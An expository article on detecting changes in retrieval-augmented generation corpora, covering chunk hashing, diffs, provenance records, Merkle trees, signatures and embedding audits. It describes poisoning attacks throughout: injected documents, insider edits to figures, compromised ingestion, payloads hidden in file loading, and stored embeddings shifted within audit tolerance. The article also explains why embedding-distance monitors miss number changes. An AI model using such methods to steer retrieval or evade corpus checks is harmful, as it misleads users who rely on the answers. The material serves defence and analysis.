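# Tracking Changes in the Document Collections Behind Retrieval-Augmented Generation

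## How documents become answers and how a corpus changes

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) has a language model answer questions from a collection of documents, called the corpus, instead of relying only on what it learned in training. When someone asks a question, a search program finds passages in the corpus that look relevant and adds them to the model's instructions, and the model writes its answer from them. Companies use RAG to answer questions about their own policies and products, and public agencies use it for guidance on taxes and benefits.

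People and programs keep editing the corpus, so the answers can change while the model and its instructions stay the same. Lewis and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that introduced the term. They took copies of Wikipedia from December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the same model who held 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between those dates. The model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. With mismatched years, it named only 12% of the 2018 leaders from the 2016 copy and 4% of the 2016 leaders from the 2018 copy. Lewis and colleagues presented this as an advantage because they could update the system without retraining it. It also means that anyone who edits the documents can change the answers, and the person asking doesn't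 see the edits.

### From source document to answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the pipeline into an offline part, which prepares the documents, and an online part, which runs for each question. A change to a document enters through the offline part.

Source documents arrive as PDFs, web pages, wiki pages and word-processor files. An extraction program pulls out the plain text and, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends, keeps headings, timestamps and authorship as metadata attached to the text. Extraction can change the stored text even when a reader of the original would notice no difference. For instance, if someone saves a page as a two-column PDF, the program may read straight across both columns. Attackers also exploit this difference between what a reader sees and what the program extracts. *A Survey of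 Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit called PhantomText that hides its payload in the file-loading process.

A chunking program then cuts the text into chunks, passages that the system stores and retrieves as single units. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, suggests chunks of 128 to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) for questions about single facts, and whole paragraphs for legal text. The simplest programs cut after a fixed number of tokens, wherever that falls in the text. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) warn in *When Knowledge Changes* that such a cut can separate "a disclaimer from its clause".

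Editing a page can also move its chunk boundaries. With fixed-size chunking, inserting ten words near the top shifts every later boundary by ten words, so chunks far from the edit begin and end in different places. *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 120 pairs of successive Wikipedia revisions, counting a chunk as new unless it matched an old one byte for byte. In one English article, the edit amounted to 0.13% of the text, but fixed-size chunking reprocessed 49% of the article. A program that prefers to cut at paragraph breaks reprocessed 8%. Across the 28 English articles with small edits, the averages were 46% and 25%, respectively. The number of changed chunks is therefore a poor guide to the size of an edit, and a monitor that counts them can raise an alarm over a trivial insertion.

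Some pipelines also discard very short chunks before any search begins. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) drops chunks of fewer than 20 tokens and checks whether the correct answer survives that step, because a search can't find a fact that has already been removed.

Next, an embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar embeddings. Most systems embed each chunk separately, so editing one chunk doesn't change the embeddings of the others. In late chunking, which Tang and colleagues also describe, the model processes the entire document before deriving the chunk embeddings, so a new sentence on page one can change the embedding of a paragraph on page nine. Replacing the embedding model changes every embedding. Because old and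 new embeddings are not comparable, Roitman advises keeping a separate index for each model during the changeover.

The index is a searchable copy of the corpus, stored as chunks and their embeddings, and it can become outdated when the corpus changes. *LENS* (2026) tested this by enlarging a corpus without rebuilding the index, and two conventional RAG systems lost most of their ability to answer from the new documents. To update an edited document, Roitman deletes every chunk that carries its identifier, then chunks and embeds the new version. This works only while the identifier stays the same. If the identifier is the file's path, renaming the file changes it, so the old chunks stay in the index and compete with the new ones in later searches.

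When a question comes in, the system embeds it with the same model and compares it with the chunks, usually by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers:

similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

The retriever returns the top-k, the k highest-ranked chunks, where k is often five or ten. A new document can push the chunk with the right answer from fifth place to sixth, even though the similarity scores of existing chunks stay the same. If k is five, the model no longer receives that chunk.

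Many systems combine this with a keyword search, commonly a formula named BM25, and there even the scores of untouched chunks move. For a chunk d and a question q made up of words t:

BM25(d, q) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / avgdl)]

Here f(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, |d| is the chunk's length, and k₁ and b are constants that the operator tunes. Two other quantities depend on the whole index. avgdl is the average chunk length, and IDF(t) is a weight that rises as a word becomes rarer. Suppose an index holds 1,000 chunks and 10 of them contain the word "sabbatical". Under a common definition of IDF, the word's weight is about 4.6. If 20 more chunks containing it are imported, the weight drops to about 3.5, for the original 10 as well as the new ones. A question that mentions sabbaticals and something else may now bring up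 different chunks, even though no one has edited them.

Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question together with each retrieved chunk and reorders the results. It cannot recover a chunk that the search did not return. The system then places the selected chunks in a prompt with the question, and the language model writes the answer. A chunk's position in the prompt still matters, because models make less use of material in the middle of a long prompt, which Roitman lists as a common failure. In agentic systems, where the model decides whether to search again, changing one chunk can also change the next query and so lead to documents that a single search would not have found.

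No step in this chain normally raises an error when the right chunk goes missing. The search still returns k chunks, and the model usually writes a plausible answer from them.

### Kinds of change

The table shows what each kind of change can affect. An in-place edit changes the text of a document already in the corpus. Reorganisation means moving, renaming, splitting, merging or reformatting documents without intending to change their content.

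| Change | Stored text | Chunk boundaries | Ranking | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a document | Gains new text; existing text stays the same | New document only | New chunks compete with old ones; keyword scores shift across the index | Can gain a fact or a contradiction, or lose a chunk that drops out of the top-k |
| In-place edit | Changes in one document | Can move from the edit to the end of the document | Shifts for the edited chunk and any chunk whose boundaries moved | Should follow a changed fact; can also change after a rewording |
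| Delete a document | Loses text | No effect on other documents | Lower-ranked chunks move up | Should become "not known"; can instead come from a weaker chunk or from the model's training |
| Move or rename | Same text; new path, title or identifier | Usually the same | Can shift if the search filters by folder, if chunks include titles, or if old copies remain | New citation; sometimes a new answer |
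| Split or merge | Same sentences in different documents | Change wherever a document now begins or ends | Can shift for every chunk from those documents | Can change although no sentence did |
| Re-chunk | Same source text, cut differently | Change throughout | Can shift throughout | Can change |
| Re-embed | Same | Usually the same | Can shift throughout | Can change |

The changes in the last four rows don't involve rewriting any sentences. A reviewer who compares old and new wording will find nothing to object to, but the answers may still change.

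Whether an answer should change depends on what changed in the corpus. According to Kim and colleagues, reformatting an irrelevant document should not affect the answer, an updated figure should appear in it, and removing the supporting evidence should lead the system to express uncertainty. An unchanged answer can therefore be an error. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) reports that individual answers can shift as a corpus grows while overall accuracy barely changes, so stable accuracy does not show that the answers stayed the same.

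For example, a company's employees might consult its staff handbook through a RAG assistant. One page contains the rule that everyone may work remotely up to three days a week and, a little further down, the exception that contractors must work on site. When the handbook grows too long, the company splits it into several documents. The rule goes into a document on working arrangements and the exception into another on contractors, both with their exact wording unchanged.

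### Benign and adversarial changes

"Benign" and "adversarial" describe the intent behind a change, regardless of whether it causes harm. A well-meant edit can mislead thousands of people, and an attack can fail. In the literature, "poisoning" means adding or altering documents to make the system give the answers an attacker wants.

The changed text may not reveal why someone changed it. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, gives the example of a US tax document in which someone changes the standard deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The edit could come from an attacker with a valid login, a clerk who mistyped the figure or, in a year when the deduction rose by $500, a conscientious editor. All three would leave the same text in the file, so telling them apart requires outside evidence: the tax authority's announcement, the date, the account that made the change and perhaps a conversation with its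 owner. Even that evidence may not distinguish the attacker from the careless clerk. Similarly, someone who split the handbook to separate the rule from its exception would submit the same files as a colleague who only wanted shorter pages.

A program that examines only the text can at best find changes that are wrong or unusual. Telling whether a wrong change was an accident or an attack requires evidence about the people and events behind it. Much of the damage can be repaired without knowing the cause, because the operator has to correct the figure either way. The operator does need to know the cause when deciding whether to retrain the clerk or close the account.

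### Four sources of harmful change

Researchers have concentrated on outsiders who add documents. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists places where this can happen, including indexed web pages, shared documentation and third-party imports. The attacker does not need access to the model or the search software. The added document only has to rank in the top-k for the target question and steer the answer. Four of the five earlier attacks that Patil tabulates inject new documents. For systems that take in new material continuously, *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) assumes an attacker who supplies between 0.1% and 5% of the incoming stream.

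An outsider can also edit a public source, such as a Wikipedia article, and wait for the organisation to copy it in. The organisation's import program then makes the change under its own account and on its usual schedule, so the log shows a routine update from an approved source. Volunteers may correct the article within the hour, but the copy in the corpus stays wrong until the next import.

An insider is someone with valid permission to change the corpus who misuses that permission, or whose account an attacker has taken over. Insiders can make in-place edits to documents that staff already trust, and the records of who changed what will still be valid. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* allows for this by assuming that an item with a valid record of its origin may still be malicious.

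The remaining source is a compromised ingestion program, the software that extracts, chunks, embeds or stores the text. The original document stays correct but the chunk in the index is wrong. Comparing versions of the document therefore won't reveal the problem, and an investigator has to compare the stored chunks with the document they came from. A bug in a PDF reader can do the same damage without an attacker. Defences often assume this problem doesn't occur. For example, the threat model in *Bounded Provisional Visibility* excludes hidden flaws planted in the embedding model and attackers who can alter the defence's provenance records.

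Little research on defences addresses the point where all four sources enter. Xu and colleagues reviewed studies made public up to April 2026 and found that 42 of 64 papers on attacks studied ones that begin by planting malicious content before retrieval, while only 4 of 56 papers on defences studied ones that act mainly on the stored knowledge. Most of the defences in the survey act later, once the altered chunk is already in the index. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, not how often such attacks happen.

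## Recording changes with hashes, diffs and chunk histories

To find a harmful change, an operator needs a record of what the corpus contained before the change. Comparing two copies of a large corpus word by word after every import is slow, and most of the text is the same in both. Pipelines therefore compare short fingerprints of the texts first, then compare the words only where the fingerprints differ.

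### From fingerprint to diff

The usual fingerprint for a text is a cryptographic hash, most commonly SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. Changing a comma produces an unrelated hash, so a mismatch shows that two texts differ but not by how much.

To build the record, a program first normalises the extracted text, removing trivial differences such as trailing spaces. It then hashes every document and chunk and compares the hashes with those from the last snapshot. Documents with matching hashes need no more work. In the other documents, chunks with matching hashes can keep their embeddings. The program then runs a text diff on the old and new versions of whatever changed and stores the result with the date.

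Normalisation can hide real edits. The prototype in *LiveVectorLake* (Prajapati, 2026) strips whitespace and ignores letter case before hashing. If an editor corrects "aids" to "AIDS" in a benefits document, the hash in such a system stays the same and the old text remains in the index. Too little normalisation causes false alarms. When Bian and colleagues compared two versions of a scientific paper in a pilot, the handling of citations during extraction created differences in passages that no one had edited.

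The operator also has to decide what goes into the hash. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, hashes a chunk's text together with its metadata, and GitLab's *Code Embeddings* derives a chunk's identifier from the project, the file path and the content. With either scheme, moving a file changes the hash of every chunk in it. Prajapati hashes the text alone, so a paragraph keeps its hash when it moves. An operator who stores both kinds of hash can recognise a move because the text hash stays the same while the other one changes.

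According to its documentation, LangChain's *index* function uses the older SHA-1 hash function by default, and "a motivated attacker could craft two different texts" with the same SHA-1 key. If reviewers approve documents by hash, an attacker could show them one text and later supply the other. LangChain recommends a stronger function for new applications.

Once the hashes have narrowed the search, a diff finds the edit. Myers (1986), in *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations*, gave the classic method, which became the basis for a new version of the Unix diff program. It finds the shortest edit script, meaning the fewest deletions and insertions that turn one text into the other. Take a line from the staff handbook:

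- Old: Staff may work remotely three days
- New: Staff may now work remotely two days

Picture a grid with the old words along the top and the new words down the side. A step to the right deletes an old word, and a step down inserts a new one. Where the two words match, a diagonal step keeps the word at no cost. The cheapest route from the top left corner to the bottom right is the shortest edit script, and the algorithm looks for it by allowing one more paid step at a time:

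- **Cost 0:** It keeps "Staff may" and stops, because "work" doesn't match "now".
- **Cost 1:** Inserting "now" lets it keep "work remotely". Deleting "work" instead leads nowhere.
- **Cost 2:** It can now delete "three" or insert "two", but neither step alone leads to another match.
- **Cost 3:** After both steps it keeps "days" and reaches the corner.

The script is therefore: insert "now", delete "three", insert "two". If the old text has N words, the new one has M and the two share L words in the same order, the length of the script is

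D = N + M − 2L = 6 + 7 − (2 × 5) = 3

For each number of edits, the algorithm stores only the furthest point it has reached on each diagonal of the grid. In the worst case its running time grows with (N + M) × D, so it is fast for a long document with a few edits and slow for a complete rewrite.

The length of the edit script is a poor measure of a change's importance. Adding "now" to the handbook line doesn't change its meaning, while replacing "three" with "two" takes away a day of remote work. Inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning in one step, while rewording a page without changing its meaning can take hundreds. A diff of this kind also has no operation for moving text. When the company splits its handbook, the diff shows a long deletion from the old file and a long insertion in each new one, and a reviewer has to work out that the sentences are the same. Matching chunk hashes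 can help the reviewer if the chunks still begin and end in the same places.

### Why ten words can change every hash

Suppose a program cuts a 1,000-word document into five 200-word chunks, and someone then inserts ten words after word 50. The table shows which of the original words each chunk contains.

| Chunk | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–200 | 1–50, the ten new words, 51–190 |
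| 2 | 201–400 | 191–390 |
| 3 | 401–600 | 391–590 |
| 4 | 601–800 | 591–790 |
| 5 | 801–1,000 | 791–990 |
| 6 | None | 991–1,000 |

All five hashes change, and a sixth chunk appears. The pipeline has to embed all 1,010 words again, although a diff of the whole document would show only the ten new ones. The sixth chunk contains only the document's last ten words, perhaps 13 tokens, so a pipeline that discards chunks of fewer than 20 tokens would drop those words from the index because of an edit near the document's beginning.

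If a document has five 200-word sections and the program splits it at their headings, adding ten words to the first section changes only the first chunk's hash. The pipeline then re-embeds that 210-word chunk instead of all 1,010 words.

Bian and colleagues inserted text equal to 1% of an article at its start, middle or end. With fixed-size chunks, the program had to embed the entire article again after an insertion at the start, but only about 12% of it after one at the end. With a program that prefers to split at paragraph breaks, the average share embedded again stayed below 30% for all three positions. They tested only five articles, but the same pattern follows from the arithmetic of the example.

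Content-defined chunking is another remedy. It comes from storage systems that save space by keeping only one copy of repeated data. *Benchmarking Content-Defined Chunking Algorithms for Data Deduplication* (2026) explains that the early versions slide a small window along the file and compute a hash of its contents at every position. They use a rolling hash, which is quick to update as the window moves, and cut the file wherever the hash matches a chosen pattern. If the pattern is eight zero bits at the end of the hash, a cut falls about once every 256 positions. Each cut depends only on the text inside the window, so inserting ten words can add or remove a cut nearby, but text further on is cut in the same places as before.

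In practice the method needs limits on chunk length, and these weaken that guarantee. *The Chonkers Algorithm* (2025) points out that one classic version keeps its cuts stable but meets its target sizes only on average, so an attacker can write text that breaks the size limits. In some faster versions, an edit can move boundaries arbitrarily far from the edited text. The implementation that Bian and colleagues tested rejected 4 of 62 Chinese articles because it treats text between spaces as one unit, and those articles contained unbroken runs longer than its maximum chunk.

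In their tests on real Wikipedia revisions, fixed-size chunking re-embedded 57% of the text of the average edited English article, compared with 43% for content-defined chunking and 38% for paragraph-first chunking. The Chinese figures were 68%, 54% and 56%. Which of the two better methods re-embedded less text depended on the chunk lengths chosen. Boundaries can also shift in paragraph-first chunking, because it packs several paragraphs into a chunk and an edit can change how it groups the later ones. All three methods found the evidence for the test questions between 95% and 98% of the time, so re-embedding less text did not clearly hurt retrieval.

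In a subset of 17 articles, about half of the text that fixed-size chunking re-embedded was in chunks whose full text already appeared in the previous version. A program can search the old document for the text of each "new" chunk before showing it to anyone, which would remove these chunks from the queue.

### What to store with each chunk

A diff shows what changed but not where the change came from or who accepted it. Chunk provenance is a record of a chunk's source, version, author and processing steps. RAND's *Data Provenance* quotes IBM's definition, which covers both where data came from and how it has been transformed. The table lists the fields that would let an investigator reconstruct a chunk's history.

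| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Source address | Where can someone read the original? |
| Document version and hash | Which wording of the document produced this chunk? |
| Position in the document | What came before and after it? |
| Hash of the previous version | What did this chunk replace? |
| Author | Whose account changed the text? |
| Approver | Who accepted the change into the corpus? |
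| Extraction program and settings | Could the program have altered the text? |
| Chunking settings | Why does the chunk begin and end here? |
| Embedding model and version | Which other embeddings can a search compare it with? |
| Effective dates | When does the stated rule apply? |
| Indexed from and until | When could the assistant retrieve the chunk? |

The last two fields, the effective date and the indexing date, are easy to confuse. If a new travel policy takes effect on 1 January but reaches the index on 9 January, an assistant asked on 5 January would still answer from the old one. An auditor needs the effective date to find out which rule applied that day, and the indexing date to find out why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

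Existing designs store only some of these fields. LangChain's record manager keeps a hash, the time of writing and a source identifier. Prajapati adds a version number, the previous version's hash, the paragraph's position and the times it entered and left the live index. GitLab stores the source file's identifier and the chunk's offset and length, which is enough to reorder the chunks and rebuild the file. Neither LangChain's list nor Prajapati's includes an author or an approver. An operator with such a record could tell when the standard deduction in a tax document became $15,500, but would have to search other logs to find out who changed it.

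When those fields exist, they narrow the search quickly. If the source document still contains $15,000, the error occurred during extraction or a later step. If it contains $15,500, the author field identifies the account that made the change, but not the intent behind it. Signing the record would reveal later tampering with it but wouldn't ensure that the figure is correct.

### Updating and deleting chunks

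Replacing all of an edited document's chunks, as Roitman does, avoids mixing old and new text but requires re-embedding unchanged passages. A pipeline with chunk hashes can replace just the chunks that changed. If identical paragraphs in several documents share one embedding, the pipeline must check that no other document uses a chunk before deleting it.

In an example from LangChain's documentation, someone changes the word "doggy" to "puppy" in a file named doggy.txt. With the default setting, the program adds the new text without deleting the old, so both versions stay in the index. With "incremental" cleanup, it deletes the old text after adding the new, so a search can still briefly return both.

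Deleted source files are harder to handle because incremental cleanup only examines sources that appear in the current run. Their chunks become orphans that remain searchable. The "full" mode removes these orphans by deleting everything the current run did not load, which makes an incomplete run dangerous. If a connection fails and the program treats the half of the corpus it received as the whole, full cleanup deletes the other half. Glean's *Indexing modes*, the documentation for a commercial search product, accordingly rates a full crawl as never safe to run partially.

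Orphans can also delay the effects of a reorganisation. Suppose the company replaces its handbook with several shorter files and the pipeline uses incremental cleanup. The old handbook's chunks stay in the index, including one that contains both the remote-work rule and the exception for contractors, so the assistant may keep giving the complete answer for months. When someone runs a full cleanup, that chunk disappears and the exception can drop out of the answer, even though nobody edited a document that day. Someone checking only recent edits would miss the cause, so the log needs to include cleanup runs too.

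Many systems mark a chunk as deleted instead of erasing it, so that searches no longer return it but its text remains available for later investigation. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (Singh and Weems, 2026) stores old and new versions in the same index and flags the current ones as "is_latest". Every search then has to filter on that flag, because a query without the filter can return withdrawn text.

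The filter also has to run before the search engine selects the top-k chunks. Singh and Weems found that one way of writing a filtered query made their search engine pick the nearest chunks from the entire index before filtering them. When they restricted a search to certain chapters this way, it often returned nothing, because none of the nearest chunks came from those chapters. Old versions could cause the same failure. A page with twenty past revisions has twenty near-copies of each passage. These have nearly identical embeddings, so they could fill the top-k before the filter removes them.

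Prajapati avoids this by separating the two. A "hot" store contains only current chunks, and a "cold" store keeps every version. To answer a question about a past date t, the system first selects the chunks for which

valid_from ≤ t < valid_to

and only then ranks them by similarity, so text written after that date can't get into the results. The outcome may still differ slightly from what users saw at the time. The live store finds near neighbours with a fast approximate search, while the historical query compares the question with every valid chunk. It shows what the assistant could have retrieved on that date, and only a log of the original search would show what it did retrieve. Whether version records also make answers more accurate is a separate question, which the developers of a system called VersionRAG tested.

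### How much work hashing saves

LiveVectorLake splits documents at paragraph breaks, hashes each paragraph with SHA-256 and embeds only those with new hashes. Prajapati reports that it reprocesses 10–15% of the content after an update, compared with 85–95% for a standard pipeline that embeds every edited document in full. The test used 100 synthetic documents of 5,000 to 8,000 words, each in five versions. Searches typically took 65 milliseconds for current text and 1.2 seconds for historical text.

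The published totals don't fit the headline figure. The final version of the corpus had about 1,200 chunks, and the history held about 12,000. If the corpus began at a similar size and each of the four updates replaced 10–15% of it, the history should contain fewer than 2,000 chunks. The published pseudocode writes every chunk to the history at each update, changed or not, but even that would give only about 6,000. The totals could fit if the earlier versions were much longer than the last one, but the paper doesn't mention this.

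The rule for detecting changes also has a problem. It labels a paragraph "modified" if the hash at its position differs from the one previously there. If the system follows the rule as written, inserting one paragraph at the top moves all the others down a place and marks each of them as modified. This is the same boundary problem, with paragraphs instead of words. Prajapati checked 50 document updates by hand and found that the system identified all 147 changes with no false alarms. Either the code handles shifted paragraphs better than the written rule does, or the test edits seldom shifted any.

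Singh and Weems measured the same kind of saving on 21 public-domain books. Their method, delta ingestion, hashes chapters as well as chunks, so it can skip an unchanged chapter without examining its contents. The table converts their figures for reused embeddings into the share recomputed and lists them with the other results.

| Test | Kind of edit | Share embedded again |
|---|---|---|
| Prajapati, 100 synthetic documents | Simulated updates | 10–15% |
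| Singh and Weems, 21 books | One added paragraph | 0.4–5.6% |
| Singh and Weems, 21 books | Typo fixes | 1.0–5.6% |
| Singh and Weems, 21 books | One rewritten chapter | 0.3–12.9% |
| Singh and Weems, 21 books | Complete rewrite | 100% |
| Bian and colleagues, 58 English Wikipedia articles | Real revisions, paragraph-first chunks | 38% |
| Bian and colleagues, 58 Chinese Wikipedia articles | Real revisions, paragraph-first chunks | 56% |

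The share depends mostly on the length of the document and the size of the edit, since one paragraph is a much larger part of a two-page policy than of a novel. Wikipedia revisions also include major rewrites, and Bian and colleagues counted only articles that someone had edited. In a company where staff edit a tenth of the documents each month, even 50% per edited document would come to about 5% of the corpus, if documents are of similar length. Unedited documents don't explain LiveVectorLake's lower figure of 10–15%, though. Its baseline embeds only the documents that changed and still processed 85–95% of the content, so nearly all the documents must have changed at each step. The 10–15% is therefore close to a figure per edited document, which is plausible for small local edits but too low as a general expectation.

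Synthetic documents and simulated edits can show that unchanged paragraphs keep their embeddings and old versions remain available, but not how much an organisation would save, because the researchers chose the edits. Neither set of tests includes splitting or merging documents, or extracting the same PDF with a new program, which could change most of the hashes at once. Perfect change detection also follows from the method, since comparing exact hashes will catch any difference that survives normalisation. Neither experiment on updates tested whether the changed text was correct or whether the answers changed.

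### One hash for the whole corpus

An insider who can edit the corpus may also be able to edit the list of hashes. To guard against this, an operator can use a Merkle tree to reduce the list to a single 32-byte hash and give that hash to an outside party to check the list against. The hash is short enough to print in a newspaper.

The tree starts with the hash of every chunk. A program joins these in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until one hash, the root, remains. For four chunks:

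- h₁ = H(chunk 1), and likewise for h₂, h₃ and h₄
- h₁₂ = H(h₁ followed by h₂), and h₃₄ = H(h₃ followed by h₄)
- root = H(h₁₂ followed by h₃₄)

Changing chunk 3 changes h₃, then h₃₄ and then the root. In *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, Ali and Cassioli (2026) also add a label such as "leaf" or "node" before each hashing step, so an attacker can't pass off an intermediate hash as a piece of data.

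The tree also allows a short proof that a chunk belongs to a snapshot. Someone who has chunk 3 and a trusted copy of the root needs only h₄ and h₁₂ to calculate the root and compare. The proof needs one hash from each level below the root. Each level has half as many hashes as the one below it, so a million chunks need 20 levels (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). The proof is then about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, while the full list of hashes would take 32 megabytes.

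IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, calls this an inclusion proof. It also describes a consistency proof, which shows that a later state of a log still contains an earlier state unchanged. Logs of website security certificates use both. A corpus can't satisfy a consistency proof, since people are supposed to edit it, but a log of its changes can. An auditor could then confirm that nobody had removed last month's entries from the log.

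Merkle trees also help synchronise an index. Stribling, in *Securely indexing large codebases*, describes how the code editor Cursor gives each file a hash and each folder a hash based on its contents. To find changes, the program compares the user's tree with the server's copy and opens only folders whose hashes differ. In a project with 50,000 files, this avoids sending about 3.2 megabytes of names and hashes at every update. Files that disappear from the user's computer also disappear from the server, which prevents orphans.

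Following the folder structure also gives each document its own branch, so inserting a chunk moves only chunks in that document. If a program instead numbers all the chunks in one sequence, an insertion near the start moves every later chunk to a new place in the tree. Ali and Cassioli had this problem with tables. Their hashes included row numbers, so inserting one row into a 20-row table made the system flag all the later rows.

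The root alone shows only that something has changed. To locate the change, the investigator needs the old tree or an authentic copy of the data, which can be checked against the root. Ali and Cassioli acknowledge that a signed list of all the hashes would locate a single change just as well. An operator checking its own corpus can easily store the 32-megabyte list and may find it simpler to use. The tree is more useful to an outsider who holds only the root and wants to check one cited passage. A regulator could use it to confirm that the company's remote-work rule was in the corpus on a given day. That proof would not show whether the exception for contractors was in another document that the assistant never retrieved.

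## What can be proved about signatures, embeddings and majority votes

A matching hash proves only that a text's bytes haven't changed. A digital signature links those bytes to a key. The publisher uses a private key to compute a short value from the document. Anyone with the matching public key can check that value, but producing it requires the private key. A valid signature proves that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes, as long as the checker has the right public key and nobody has found a way to forge signatures.

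A valid signature doesn't prove that the text is true. A tax office can sign a page with a misprint in it. The signature on last year's page also stays valid this year, so an assistant can quote an outdated deduction from a properly signed source. And a signature on a document doesn't cover what the pipeline later makes from it, such as chunks and embeddings.

### An insider with a valid key

The first version of the RAGShield paper relied heavily on signatures. Patil compared poisoning a corpus to inserting malicious code into a software update, and borrowed the software industry's remedy, a signed record of origin for every item. Each record held the document's hash, source, trust level (between 0.1 and 1.0), time and signature. The system refused any document with a missing or invalid signature. In Patil's formula, the signature covers the hash, source and time but not the trust level.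 Someone able to edit the record could therefore raise a public comment's trust level from 0.3 to 1.0 without invalidating the signature, unless the system looks up the level by the source's name every time.

An insider doesn't need such a gap. A provenance check takes the document, its signature and a list of trusted keys, and passes the document if the signature matches. An insider with a trusted key can sign any text, including false statements, and it will pass. A stronger signature scheme doesn't prevent this, because the insider's signature is genuine. In Patil's test on 500 Wikipedia passages and 200 questions, with signature checks alone, documents from outsiders never succeeded, but insiders succeeded on 8% of the questions, the same rate as with no defence.

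The same version contains a theorem about outsiders. If a share p of the corpus has valid signatures and the attacker can't sign, then

attack success ≤ (1 − p) × success without the defence

The proof doesn't support the conclusion that signing 99% of documents would limit an attack that normally works 90% of the time to a success rate of at most 0.9%. If the system rejects every new unsigned document, outsiders can't add anything, and their success rate is zero whatever share of documents is signed. If it still accepts some, the attacker needs only a few. Patil cites an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five texts in a collection of millions, and five texts fit easily into the unsigned 1%. An operator should ask whether new unsigned documents can still get in, because the share already signed has little bearing on the risk.

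For insiders, Patil gives a formula in place of a guarantee:

defence = D + (1 − D) × F

D is the chance that a check of the content catches the change, and F is the chance that investigators later identify who made it. Suppose D is 50% and F is 80%. The formula gives 90%, but it counts identifying the culprit as equal to protecting the reader. In 40 of every 100 attacks, the false text gets past the check and investigators trace it only afterwards. Signatures do help with F, since investigators have little evidence without them.

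The system in the paper's current version still checks signatures when documents enter the corpus, but it relies mainly on comparing a document's figures with those in other sources. Insiders who changed single numbers in existing documents had succeeded 17.5% of the time despite signatures and the first version's content checks, because the content checks covered only new documents.

### How far a changed number moves an embedding

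Patil argues that an operator can't catch such edits when they change numbers by comparing a chunk's old and new embeddings and flagging large movements. He supports this with a proof and measurements.

The proof concerns embedding models that compute one vector for each token and then average them. Let e be the passage's embedding before the edit and e′ the embedding after it. The passage has n tokens, the edit changes t of them, and B is the furthest that any one token's vector can move. Then

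‖e − e′‖ ≤ (t/n) · B

This follows from subtracting one average from the other. The vectors of the unedited tokens cancel out, leaving t differences, each no larger than B, and the averaging divides their sum by n. If the passage has 200 tokens and the changed figure takes up three, the embedding can move by at most 1.5% of B, and this limit shrinks as the passage gets longer.

The weak step is the cancelling. It assumes that editing a token leaves the vectors of all the other tokens as they were. That holds for older methods that look up a fixed vector for each word. In a transformer, the design behind current embedding models, every layer recomputes each token's vector from the tokens around it, so changing "15,000" can also change the vectors for "standard" and "deduction". If an unedited token's vector can move by as much as C, the correct bound is

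‖e − e′‖ ≤ (t/n) · B + ((n − t)/n) · C

Without knowing more about the model, we can only safely assume that C may be as large as B. The right-hand side then becomes B, without the factor t/n, which is the same bound as for rewriting the whole passage. A smaller problem is that the inequality limits distance, while detectors usually measure angle. If the averaged vector is short, a small movement can change its angle a lot.

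The case therefore rests on measurements. Patil used two models to embed 174 pairs of passages that differed in a number. The mean cosine similarity within pairs was 0.9989 for one model and 0.9979 for the other, or angles of about 2.7° and 3.7°. A detector that raises an alarm when the similarity drops by more than 0.05, or about 18°, caught none of the changes. If the pairs are a fair sample, the true detection rate could be as high as 2%, which would also be too low to be useful.

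Patil attributes this to the models placing texts by topic, since a page about the standard deduction has the same topic whether the figure is $15,000 or $65,000. A lower threshold would catch some of the edits, but a harmless rewording probably moves an embedding at least as far, so the operator would get an alarm for nearly every edit. A text hash already detects all 174 changes with very little computation. Because the embedding moves so little, the edited passage will also usually keep its place in the search results and reach the model for the same questions as before.

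### Auditing the stored embeddings

Conversely, the text can be correct and its embedding wrong. A compromised ingestion program could cause this, and neither a hash of the text nor a diff would reveal it. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, studied this problem in packages that carry both text and precomputed embeddings to small offline devices. The publisher's signature covers both, but it doesn't show that the embeddings match the text.

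The obvious check is to embed the text again and compare. The comparison needs some tolerance, because the same model gives slightly different numbers on different hardware. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis worked out what that tolerance costs. For a question q, let θ₁ be the angle between the question's embedding and that of the right chunk, which ranks first, and let θ₂ be the angle to the runner-up. The margin is the gap between them:

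m(q) = θ₂ − θ₁

Suppose the audit accepts any stored vector within an angle α of the recomputed one. The runner-up's stored vector can then be up to α closer to the question than it should be and still pass. If m(q) is less than α, this is enough to put the wrong chunk first. If m(q) is larger, no movement of that chunk within the tolerance is enough. The share of questions open to manipulation is therefore the share with m(q) < α, a result called the margin law. For example, if the right chunk is at 30° from the question and the runner-up is at 32°, m(q) is 2°. A tolerance of 2.56° allows the runner-up to sit at 29.44° and come first.

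An operator can calculate this share from honest embeddings and a log of past questions, without carrying out an attack. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis did so for SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, with the embedding models BGE-M3 and MiniLM.

| Lowest cosine similarity accepted | Angle | Open to manipulation, BGE-M3 | Open to manipulation, MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.24% |
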